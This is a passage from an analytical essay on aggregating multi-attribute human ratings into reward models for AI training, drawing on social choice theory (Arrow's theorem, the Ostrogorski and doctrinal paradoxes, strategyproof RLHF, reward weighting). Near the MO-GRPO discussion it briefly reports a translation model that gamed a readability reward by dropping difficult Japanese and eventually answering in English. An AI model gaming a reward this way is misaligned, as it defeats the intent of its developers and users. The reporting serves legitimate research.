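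If raters vote for what their favourite contains, a warning at the top wins by two to one, and so does a warning at the end. The answer therefore gets both. Two of the three raters consider this the worst outcome, and it loses to every alternative. The Condorcet winner is a warning at the top only. Applying Kadane's proof here would mean adding a warning at the end, but rater 2 wants that only if there is none at the top. The developer could solve this by asking how many warnings there should be and where a single warning should go. The majority would then choose one warning, at the top.

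Whether raters want detail can also depend on accuracy. Suppose all raters like detail in an accurate answer but dislike it in an inaccurate one, where it makes the error more convincing. They all rank the four combinations the same way, from best to worst: accurate and detailed, accurate and brief, inaccurate and brief, inaccurate and detailed. No sum of an accuracy score and a detail score can reproduce this unanimous ranking, because detail would have to add points when the answer is accurate and subtract them when it is inaccurate.

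Xia, Lang and Ying consider separability an "extremely demanding" restriction. They show that a weaker condition is enough to avoid such paradoxes. It lets voters' preferences on each issue depend on earlier issues in a fixed order, but not on later ones. Here the developer can ask about accuracy first and then about detail, given the accuracy. A reward model trained this way would need two scores for detail, one for accurate responses and one for inaccurate ones. The example with two warnings does not meet the weaker condition, because raters' preferences on each warning depend on the other.

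According to the Stanford chapter, raters' preferences over helpfulness and harmlessness are often not separable, because a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk. But this example only shows that a very helpful, risk-free response may not exist. A rater who wants more help and less risk in every case has separable preferences, even if no response offers both. The distinction matters in practice because asking raters better questions can deal with linked preferences but cannot create a response that the model is unable to write.

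### Y wins every attribute, X wins the vote

Votes on attributes can contradict the vote on whole responses, even when preferences are separable and the attributes have equal weight. Suppose five raters compare responses X and Y on three attributes, and each prefers the response they judge better on at least two.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Format | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Y | X | X | X |
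| Rater 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Rater 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| Rater 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Rater 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after a political writer who complained that elections mix separate issues. In an example from *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992), the Red party wins an election with 60% of the vote, even though on each issue, 60% of voters side with the Black party.

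The contradiction arises because the overall vote doesn't count how strongly each rater prefers a response. X's three supporters each favour it on two attributes out of three, while Y's two supporters favour it on all three, so 9 of the 15 individual judgments in the table are for Y.

If all eight combinations of X's and Y's attributes are available, the table also contains a majority cycle. X can be turned into Y by replacing its accuracy with Y's, then its tone, then its format. Each new version beats the previous one by three votes to two, but the last version is Y, which loses to X.

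A compromise may be available. Suppose voters support a combination if they agree with more than half of it by weight. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that when all voters share the same weights, there is always a combination that at least as many voters support as oppose and that matches the attribute-by-attribute majority on more than half of the total weight. In the table, four of the five raters each agree on two of the three attributes with a response that has Y's accuracy and tone and X's format.

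Clear majorities also prevent the paradox. If X wins the overall vote, more than half of the raters favour it on more than half of the attributes, so it receives more than a quarter of all the individual judgments. Y therefore cannot lose if it receives at least three-quarters of them. Baharav and colleagues extend this rule, which Carl Wagner found in the 1980s, to weighted attributes. They also show that when raters share the same weights, the attribute-by-attribute result is a Condorcet winner if the majority on every attribute is at least three-quarters. This condition is easy to check. Determining whether the result is a Condorcet winner in general is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

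When three-quarters of raters are on one side, two raters picked at random agree 62.5% of the time. The raters in Safe RLHF agreed somewhat more often than that on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so many of their comparisons may have had majorities this large. But these agreement rates are averages, and the paradox is a risk on contested pairs, where majorities are narrow.

### Reasons and verdicts

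Courts have a version of the same problem. Suppose a safety policy tells raters to block a response if it gives dangerous instructions and the information is hard to find elsewhere.

| | Dangerous? | Hard to find? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every rater applies the policy correctly, but the majority accepts both conditions for blocking and rejects the conclusion. This is the doctrinal paradox, or discursive dilemma, a central example in judgment aggregation. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) describes the field as the theory of combining opinions on logically connected issues. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) explains that the problem is not limited to majority voting, because Christian List and Philip Pettit had proved a general impossibility theorem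 for such judgments.

Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, compares this with the Ostrogorski paradox. The majority judgments on blocking are logically inconsistent, while in Ostrogorski's case the outcome only depends on whether the group votes on issues or on whole options. She argues that the two paradoxes have a similar structure and should be treated the same way. The difference disappears if a developer's guidelines define the better response as the one that wins at least two of three attributes, because the majority judgments on X and Y then contradict the guidelines.

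There is a good case for voting on each attribute first when the attributes are matters of fact. Suppose both conditions for blocking hold, and each of five raters independently judges each condition correctly 70% of the time. A majority gets any one condition right 84% of the time, so voting on the conditions leads to the correct decision 70% of the time. A single rater gets both conditions right 49% of the time, so a majority vote directly on whether to block is correct only 48% of the time. As more raters are added, the accuracy of voting on the conditions approaches 100%, while the accuracy of voting directly on the decision approaches zero. Voting on conditions also gives the developer reasons that match the decision, and lets experts judge accuracy while other people judge tone.

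Raters are less likely to block by mistake when they vote on the verdict. If only one of the two conditions holds, the same five raters decide correctly 93% of the time by voting on the verdict and 86% by voting on the conditions. The better method therefore depends on how often blocking is justified and which error is worse.

When the attributes are matters of taste, the case for overall verdicts is stronger. An overall verdict can reflect how much each attribute matters to the rater, how the attributes interact, and qualities that the developer forgot to list. Raters giving overall verdicts would also have rejected the answer with the joke, the emoji and the rhetorical question.

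Kadane found a parallel in votes on American state constitutions. Between 1967 and 1969, five states put a revised constitution to voters as a single package, and all five lost. Four states divided theirs into a total of 37 parts, and voters approved 35. Kadane suggests that most voters favoured reform but a few strongly opposed each part, and a package gave all of these opponents a reason to vote no. Nine states are too few to rule out other explanations, such as that the states that divided their revisions proposed more cautious changes. If he is right, dividing the question helped reform by stopping strong objections to different parts from adding up. A developer who splits feedback by attribute may lose the objections that matter most in the same way.

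Combining votes on each attribute separately also hides who is dissatisfied. Suppose one rater finds a response both inaccurate and rude, while another is happy with it. A second response seems inaccurate to the first rater and rude to the other. Both responses get one complaint about accuracy and one about tone. *On procedures for measuring deprivation and living standards of societies* (Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu, 2007) proves that a procedure cannot distinguish such cases if it combines people within each attribute first and treats them all alike. The paper is about poverty, where it matters whether the same people lack both health and education. Feedback datasets that publish only average scores, such as HelpSteer2, lose this information.

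### When the order makes no difference

The order does not matter if raters give numerical scores, all attributes have the same weights for everyone, and the developer takes averages throughout. Let s_ik be rater i's score for a response on attribute k, and w_k the weight of that attribute. With n raters,

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_k s_ik = Σ_k w_k s̄_k,

where s̄_k is the average score on attribute k. The left side averages the raters' overall totals, and the right side averages each attribute before combining them. Both add up the same numbers. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, show that the two orders always agree only under "extremely stringent conditions". As Pattanaik and colleagues summarise that result, under mild assumptions only a plain sum qualifies.

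Rounding alone can break the agreement. Nermuth describes two students with 20 course grades each, where 1 is the best grade. The woman's grades average 1.45, better than the man's 1.9. But the university rounds each student's average in every subject and then rounds the average of those results, which gives her an overall 2 and him a 1. The same could happen to a developer who rounds average ratings to whole stars before combining them. Nermuth proves that for yes-or-no and graded judgments, only veto-like rules, such as rejecting a response if any rater flags any attribute, give the same result however the judgments are grouped.

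With personal weights, averaging no longer removes the difference. If w_ik is rater i's own weight on attribute k, the average of the raters' totals is

Σ_k [w̄_k s̄_k + Cov(w_k, s_k)].

The covariance is the average across raters of (w_ik − w̄_k)(s_ik − s̄_k). It is positive if the raters who care most about an attribute give the response high scores on it, and negative if they give it low ones. It is zero if raters agree on the scores, so differing weights alone introduce no error into the average.

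Suppose two raters judge a response on accuracy and tone. An expert gives accuracy 0.9 of her weight and scores it 2, while a layperson gives it 0.3 and scores it 8. Both put their remaining weight on tone and score it 6. Averaging the weights and scores separately gives the response 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4, but the raters' own totals are 2.4 and 6.6, which average 4.5. The gap comes from the covariance between the raters' accuracy weights and accuracy scores, which is −0.9. A rival response that both raters score 5 on everything would lose if weights and scores were averaged separately, but win if the raters' totals were averaged. Experts may often both care most about accuracy and judge it most strictly, so a developer should keep each rater's weights and scores together.

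Raters could also have more say over the attributes they care about more, as Baharav and colleagues allow when each rater has their own weights. The result can conflict with a vote that counts every rater equally. Suppose four raters who put 0.875 of their weight on format want a bulleted list, and five who put 0.56 on it want prose. The list wins with a total weight of 3.5 to 2.8. But format makes up more than half of every rater's weight, so five of the nine raters will oppose any response with a list, however good the rest of it is.

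### Training that resists strategic raters

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) applies medians to reward training. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and each rater has their own weights, which can be negative. The method aims to maximise the raters' average reward.

Raters can manipulate methods that maximise this average directly by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one rater cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Response A scores (0.5, 0.5) and response B scores (0.75, 0). If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises her real reward from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, one dishonest rater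 can reduce the average reward from near its maximum to almost nothing.

Fully protecting against strategic feedback can sacrifice much of the achievable reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward with k raters, or 10% with ten raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the only strategyproof rules are those that follow one rater or choose between two fixed options.

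They therefore also assume that the model can produce every combination of feature levels within fixed limits, much as Kadane's theorem requires. Their method estimates each rater's weights, with a range of uncertainty, from that rater's comparisons. It then takes the median weight for each feature and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

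The method is approximately strategyproof. By misreporting preferences, a rater can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves this limit. If all k raters are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a similar coverage factor. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. Doubling the number of raters while keeping the second term constant requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

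The median works because the model is assumed to be able to set each feature independently. It should then raise a feature to its upper limit when the median weight is positive and reduce it to its lower limit when the median is negative. If the estimates are accurate, this amounts to a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and a rater who lies about her direction can only move the result away from what she wants.

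However, such a vote doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose a large population is split equally among the three types of rater who judged the joke, the emoji and the rhetorical question. The median weight on each feature is 0.3, so the method includes all three and everyone loses 0.4 points, however many raters take part. The mean weight is −0.13, so maximising the average would leave all three out. The √(d/k) term in the guarantee depends on the median getting close to the mean as raters are added. That is reasonable if weights are spread symmetrically, but wrong for a lopsided population like this one.

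The protection against lying can also fail when combinations are missing. Suppose A and B are the only responses available, and three raters have weights of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The medians are 1 and 0.4, so B wins with a score of 0.75 to A's 0.7. The third rater prefers A, and if she reports (0.4, 0.6) instead, the second median rises to 0.6, A's score rises to 0.8, and A wins.

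## Does Arrow's theorem return when the attributes are combined?

Splitting feedback by attribute gives a developer several rankings of the same responses, such as one for accuracy and one for tone. The developer still has to combine them into one ranking, which is the task Arrow's theorem is about. The proof doesn't require the rankings to come from people, so if each attribute counts as a voter, the theorem applies even when there is only one rater or all raters agree.

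The three drafts to the neighbour are an example. A is better than B on completeness and brevity, B is better than C on completeness and warmth, and C is better than A on warmth and brevity. A rater who prefers whichever draft is better on more attributes therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Cycles within one person

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) looked for such cycles by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

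| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Each partner beats one of the others on two of the three attributes, in the same circular pattern as the drafts. Seventeen students (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. May explained that they had in effect taken a majority vote across the attributes. He concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately, because utilities, like rewards, are numbers and cannot form a cycle. If May was right, some raters' overall preferences do not fit any reward function, even one fitted to that rater alone.

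Later researchers questioned whether such counts prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic adviser who teaches in three buildings and always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes from day to day.

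May's students could have done something similar. Suppose each student judged every pair on a single attribute, picked at random each time. Each choice in the cycle then has a probability of 2/3, so a student makes all three with probability 8/27. That predicts about 18 cycles among 62 students, and May found 17. We therefore cannot tell from his count whether those 17 students took a majority vote across attributes or shifted their attention between them.

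Regenwetter and colleagues use a stricter test. If someone's choices come from a changing mixture of consistent rankings, then for any three options

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1,

where P is the share of occasions on which the person chooses the first option over the second. The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time would have to choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered data from more than 20 studies, many of them designed to produce cycles, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. Wang, He and He, in *Transitive mate preferences*, returned to May's subject with repeated choices between pairs of potential partners. Overall, four models with consistent preferences explained the choices better than four models that allowed cycles.

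Stable cyclic preferences within one person therefore seem to be uncommon, which is reassuring for anyone who fits a reward function to one rater's choices. But a developer who combines attributes by counting them still gets a cycle among the drafts, whatever the rater's own preferences are.

### Do attributes count as voters?

Engineers face the same problem when they compare designs on weight, cost and safety. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies fully to such choices. According to *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018), Franssen considered choosing by several criteria structurally identical to choosing by several voters, since both turn several rankings into one. Scott and Antonsson had argued in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly. They pointed out that many engineering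 methods explicitly compare degrees of preference, which voting does not.

Scott and Antonsson also argued that engineering criteria are usually single-peaked, because for almost any requirement, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Gaertner answers with four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power.

| Criterion | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Low weight | a, b, c, d |
| Power relative to weight | c, b, d, a |
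| Low cost | d, a, b, c |

Design a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, each on two of the three criteria. Every criterion has a clear direction, but Black's theorem requires a single line along which every criterion's ranking is single-peaked, and here each criterion has its own line. The same is true of the three drafts, where more of every attribute is always better.

Philosophers of science have had a parallel debate. Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for choosing between theories (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and held that scientists can reasonably weigh them in different ways, which leaves too many acceptable rules for combining them. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) treats the criteria as voters, in which case Arrow's theorem implies that there are no acceptable rules.

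Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options. Many scientific disputes involve just two theories, but Okasha argues that this doesn't avoid the problem, because many other choices involve more. Feedback on AI responses also usually compares two at a time, but a reward model has to rank far more than two.

### Which condition could a developer drop?

Hardly anyone wants to drop the condition that a response better on every attribute should rank higher. The other conditions are more open to dispute.

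Michael Morreau objected to the requirement that the rule handle every profile. As *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) reports, he argued that some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. If one theory is simpler than another, no experimental result could have changed that. Length works the same way for AI responses, because a 50-word answer is shorter than a 200-word one whoever rates it. Okasha accepts the point but replies that Arrow's result can still hold on a smaller domain. John Weymark worked out a case with two criteria that never produce ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. An acceptable rule exists in that case, but among any three theories, one criterion alone decides at least one pair.

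Fixing the ranking on one attribute does not prevent majority cycles either. Suppose the ranking of three responses by length is always A, B, C. If the ranking by accuracy is B, C, A and the ranking by tone is C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three attributes.

A developer could also let one attribute act as a dictator, for example by ranking responses by safety and using the other attributes only to break ties. This satisfies Arrow's other conditions, and it may seem natural for safety. Okasha discusses the same idea for choosing between theories, with fit to the data as the dictator, and objects that data contain noise. Safety scores are noisy too. If one response scores 8.1 for safety and another 8.0, the difference may only reflect who happened to rate them, yet it would override any difference in accuracy. A minimum safety score avoids this problem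 for most pairs, but the developer still has to rank all the responses that pass.

### Giving up independence

Points-based methods, such as the Borda count, violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that the pairwise comparison chart that engineers often use to compare designs gives the same results as the Borda count. They call the theoretical consequences of losing independence devastating but doubt that the practical ones are as bad.

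In one test, the loss of independence often changed results. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, the addition could reverse the order of two of the original models. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude-3-Opus's rank on speed. A reward model constantly has to score new responses, so a developer who used such a rule could not rely on a fixed set of responses.

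*Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) gives an example in which three designs receive scores from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Safety | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Controllability | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Revenue | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 11 |

Design A wins on the five-point scale. If the engineers instead give 3 points to the best design on each criterion, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst, the totals become 8, 9 and 7, and B wins. Jacobs and colleagues treat both sets of numbers as rankings, where the skipped scores on the five-point scale belong to designs left out of the table. On that view, the winner depends on irrelevant alternatives.

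However, the five-point scores could also measure real differences in quality. A's four-point lead on safety would then outweigh its one-point deficits on the other three criteria. Ignoring the size of that lead, as the three-point method does, would be a mistake, especially since the method selects a design with inadequate safety. To decide between these readings, the engineers need to know whether a point of safety is worth as much as a point of yield.

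### Can scores on different attributes be compared?

Franssen disagrees with Scott and Antonsson mainly about whether Arrow's theorem returns when the attributes are combined. Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it leaves out how much better one option is than another. The economist Amartya Sen, whose approach Okasha adapts, showed that the theorem need not hold if the aggregation rule can use more information than rankings. Jacobs and colleagues summarise later results on what kind of information is enough.

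| What the scores on each attribute measure | Attributes not comparable | Attributes comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | No acceptable rule | Acceptable rules exist |
| Size of differences | No acceptable rule | Acceptable rules exist |
| Size of differences, with a true zero | No acceptable rule, unless scores cannot be negative | Acceptable rules exist |

Measuring each attribute more precisely is therefore not enough. A developer could know exactly how much more accurate A is than B and how much warmer B is than A, and still have no way to decide which difference matters more.

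Rules for combining attributes differ in which comparisons between scores they require. Of the responses about mortgages, the full page scored 9 for completeness and 2 for brevity, the paragraph scored 6 for both, and the two sentences scored 1 and 9. A rule that ranks each response by its worse score puts the paragraph first, then the full page, then the two sentences. To use this rule, the developer must be able to judge that a 2 for brevity is worse than a 6 for completeness. A weighted sum requires the developer to compare differences, such as how many points of brevity a point of completeness is worth.

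The exception in the table allows a rule that multiplies the scores. The products are 18, 36 and 9, which gives the same ranking. Doubling the completeness scale doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged, so the developer does not need a common unit. But the scores must have a true zero. If the brevity scale started ten points higher, the products would be 108, 96 and 19, and the full page would win. Ratings of one to five stars have no true zero, so this rule does not suit them.

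### Numbers that only look comparable

Developers often put scores on a common scale by setting the lowest score on each attribute to 0 and the highest to 1. Jacobs and colleagues object that this normalisation only moves the problem to the choice of scale. Normalisation can also bring back the dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose response P scores 10 for accuracy and 4 for tone, and Q scores 8 and 6. If the only other response scores 6 and 0, the normalised totals are 1.67 for P and 1.50 for Q. If the other response scores 0 and 3 instead, they are 1.33 for P and 1.80 for Q. The third response is the worst on both attributes in each case, but changing its scores changes whether P or Q wins.

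Reward models have a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a developer asks raters which of two responses is better on each attribute, then fits separate Bradley–Terry scores for each attribute. The gap between two responses' scores measures how many raters see a difference, not how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters notice that one answer is more concise, the gap in conciseness is 4.6. If 70% notice that the same answer contains a serious factual error, the gap in accuracy is 0.85. Adding the two scores without weights would put the concise, mistaken answer well ahead.

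In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* (2016), Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed solving this problem for scientific theories by using the same verbal grades for every criterion. The grades for accuracy and simplicity are comparable if "good" means the same for both, but using the same labels does not guarantee that it does. HelpSteer2's raters used the same scale for every attribute, but nearly all responses scored high on coherence, so a high score for coherence was much less of an achievement than a high score for correctness.

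Jacobs and colleagues doubt that designers can often make all their criteria comparable. Some trade-offs are possible only within limits, since no saving in cost makes up for a part that breaks. People also refuse to trade some moral values at all. A developer who refuses to trade safety for anything still has to choose between responses, so in practice the refusal becomes either a minimum standard or a rule that safety always comes first, with the drawbacks described above.

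### Asking raters about trade-offs

Developers can use multi-attribute utility theory to make scores comparable by asking what a rater would give up on one attribute to gain on another. Suppose a rater prefers shorter answers, but says she would like a 350-word answer with an accuracy of 8 as much as a 200-word answer with an accuracy of 6. For her, the gain in accuracy is worth 150 extra words. If she would accept only 50 more words to raise accuracy from 8 to 10, the second gain is worth a third as much to her as the first, although both are two points.

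The developer can measure tone in the same way. If a friendly tone is worth 100 words to her, she should prefer raising accuracy from 6 to 8 over making the answer friendly. The developer can test this prediction by asking her directly. Once every attribute has a value in the same unit, the developer adds the values to get a score for each response:

v(y) = v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + v_k(y_k).

Ranking responses by these scores cannot produce a cycle. The order of two responses depends only on their own scores, no attribute has to be a dictator, and a response that is better on every attribute always ranks higher. The theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses more than rankings. If A's completeness score in the drafts example rises from 3 to 9, no attribute's ranking changes, so counting attributes still produces a cycle. But a plain sum of the scores changes from a three-way tie at 6 to a win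 for A with 12.

The sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two attributes doesn't depend on the others. In this example, the gain in accuracy must be worth 150 words whether the answer is friendly or curt. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more attributes, a sum can represent a person's preferences if they meet this condition, are transitive, and satisfy some technical requirements. *On the use of utility theory in engineering design* notes that engineers rely almost exclusively on sums and a related multiplicative form, although the theory allows many others. Raters who like detail only in accurate answers would need one of those other forms.

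People may find direct questions about trade-offs hard to answer. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, infers the trade-offs from choices. *Impossible by design?* (McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, 2017) explains that participants rate, rank or choose between products that combine different levels of each attribute, and the researcher then finds the values that best explain their answers. The simplest version assumes that attributes do not interact, which the paper says is generally untrue, but it cites evidence that the resulting models still represent individual preferences accurately. For AI feedback, a developer could collect attribute scores for each response and fit the weights to a rater's overall choices, much as Cao and colleagues did for language models in *JudgeProfile*.

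Both methods rely on overall preferences, which splitting the feedback was supposed to replace. To say how many extra words a gain in accuracy is worth, a person has to judge which of two whole responses is better. The developer still needs some of these judgments, but fewer, because the trade-offs learned from some responses apply to others. The dispute over May's experiment also matters here, since someone with truly cyclic preferences would have no consistent trade-offs to find.

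McComb and colleagues argue that Arrow's theorem no longer applies once a team agrees on the criteria and how to measure them. They are right if the team also agrees on how to trade the criteria off against each other. If raters make different trade-offs, the developer still has to choose weights for everyone, and majority votes can still form the cycles described earlier.

### Evaluation metrics as voters

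A developer who doesn't want to ask about trade-offs could hope that the attributes' rankings happen to combine consistently. Gordienko and colleagues tested this using results for the 57 subjects of MMLU from HELM, a framework that measures language models in several ways. They treated performance metrics as voters and language models as candidates, so the results are not about people rating responses.

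The researchers used six metrics. Four measured accuracy and differed only in how strictly an answer had to match the expected text. The other two measured running time and output length. Combining all 42 sets of three to six metrics with 83 sets of three to nine models and 57 subjects gave 198,702 profiles.

The metrics for formal logic contain a cycle.

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
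|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The last win depends on ignoring the size of the differences, since few users would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy to save 0.08 seconds and less than one byte. Anyone willing to weigh the metrics against each other would probably put GPT-4 first, which would remove the cycle.

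In the main experiment, the majority ranking was transitive in 93.7% of profiles, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The finding of cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects comes from a separate search, which used a partly different list of six metrics. That figure overstates how common cycles are, because the search counted a subject if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three of the 22 models, which allows about 30,000 combinations per subject.

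The results depend heavily on which metrics the developer combines. These are the figures for sets of three.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Three random rankings of the same sets of models would be single-peaked 46.1% of the time. The combination with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics is single-peaked less often than that, probably because more accurate models tend to be slower or wordier. But even among the 760 profiles in which accuracy, time and length each had a different winner, about a third still met one of the conditions that guarantee a consistent majority ranking.

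Single-peaked profiles also become rarer as the number of models grows. With three metrics, they made up 92.6% of profiles for three models but only 22.6% for nine. The share of profiles with a transitive majority ranking fell less, from 98.3% to 80.0%. With random rankings, that share would have fallen from 94.4% to 14.2%. A developer who samples many responses to each prompt should therefore expect more cycles than one who samples three, but far fewer than random rankings would produce.

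The rankings have the most structure when the attributes measure nearly the same thing, which is when splitting feedback is least useful. Combining three versions of accuracy gives a consistent ranking, but so would using any one of them alone. Developers split feedback to separate conflicting qualities, such as completeness and brevity, whose rankings are least likely to have this structure. If this pattern carries over to human ratings, developers cannot count on attributes to provide the structure that overall preferences lack.

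The figure of 99.94% for two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric is also less encouraging than it looks. When two of three rankings are almost identical, they nearly always outvote the third, so efficiency has very little influence on the result. Gaertner suggests deliberately adding a closely related criterion to give a quality more weight, but a developer could do this by accident. For example, if correctness and helpfulness, which have nearly identical scores in HelpSteer2, each had one vote and brevity had a third, the majority would usually be consistent, but brevity would seldom affect the result.

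## Who sets the weights of the attributes, and how much do they decide?

When each response is better on some attributes and worse on others, the weights can decide which one wins. The three drafts to the neighbour score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) for completeness, warmth and brevity. With equal weights of 1/3, all three total 2. If one weight rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.3, the draft that scores 3 on the attribute with the higher weight wins.

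| Attribute with weight 0.4 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | A |
| Warmth | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | B |
| Brevity | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | C |

Each draft wins for exactly a third of all possible weights, so a developer could make any of them win by choosing the weights, without changing any ratings.

### Weights that change unnoticed

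The scale of the scores affects the result as much as the weights do. If raters score completeness out of 20 instead of 10, the drafts' completeness scores become 6, 4 and 2. With equal weights, A now wins with a total of 3.0, against 2.7 for B and 2.3 for C. Changing the scale has doubled the weight on completeness, although the three weights the developer listed are still equal.

Attributes scored on the same scale can also differ in influence, because some scores vary more than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average total rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1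 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

They saw the effect when training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A version of Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. On a standard test set, training raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

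Ichihara and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, so that the units no longer matter. The judge preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 68.8% of the time. But an attribute's influence now depends on how much the responses happen to differ on it. For example, nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 were coherent, so dividing by the small standard deviation would magnify minor differences in coherence.

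Correlated attributes cause another problem, because the weighted sum counts whatever they share more than once. Suppose a developer scales correctness, helpfulness and brevity to a standard deviation of 1 and weights them equally. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2. If brevity is unrelated to both, the total's covariance with correctness is (1 + 0.943)/3, or 0.65, compared with 0.33 for brevity. Correctness and helpfulness therefore each have almost twice the influence that their weights suggest.

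*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this by removing the correlations before applying the weights. With two attributes weighted a and b, the correction makes the smaller weight negative when the attributes' correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). If a developer gave correctness a weight of 1 and helpfulness 0.5, the limit would be 0.8. At HelpSteer2's correlation, the corrected weights would be about 1.59 and −0.51, so training would favour the less helpful of two equally correct responses.

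This happened in one experiment, where the rewards for correct answers and for correct formatting were nearly identical. The formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In another task, where a model called software tools, the method raised the training rewards when there were three or four of them but did not improve accuracy on new examples.

Whether the double counting needs correcting depends on where the weights came from. If a rater has said how many words she would trade for a point of accuracy, her weights already apply to the original scores and need no correction, even if those scores are correlated. If the developer meant to give half the weight to quality and half to brevity, listing quality twice is a mistake, and merging the two quality scores is simpler than adjusting the weights.

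### Whose judgment do the weights express?

There are several ways to choose weights, and they rely on different people's judgments.

| Method | Whose judgment it uses |
|---|---|
| The developer fixes the weights | The developer's |
| The developer tunes them to a benchmark | That of the people who designed and scored the benchmark |
| Training fits them to overall preferences | The raters', pooled |
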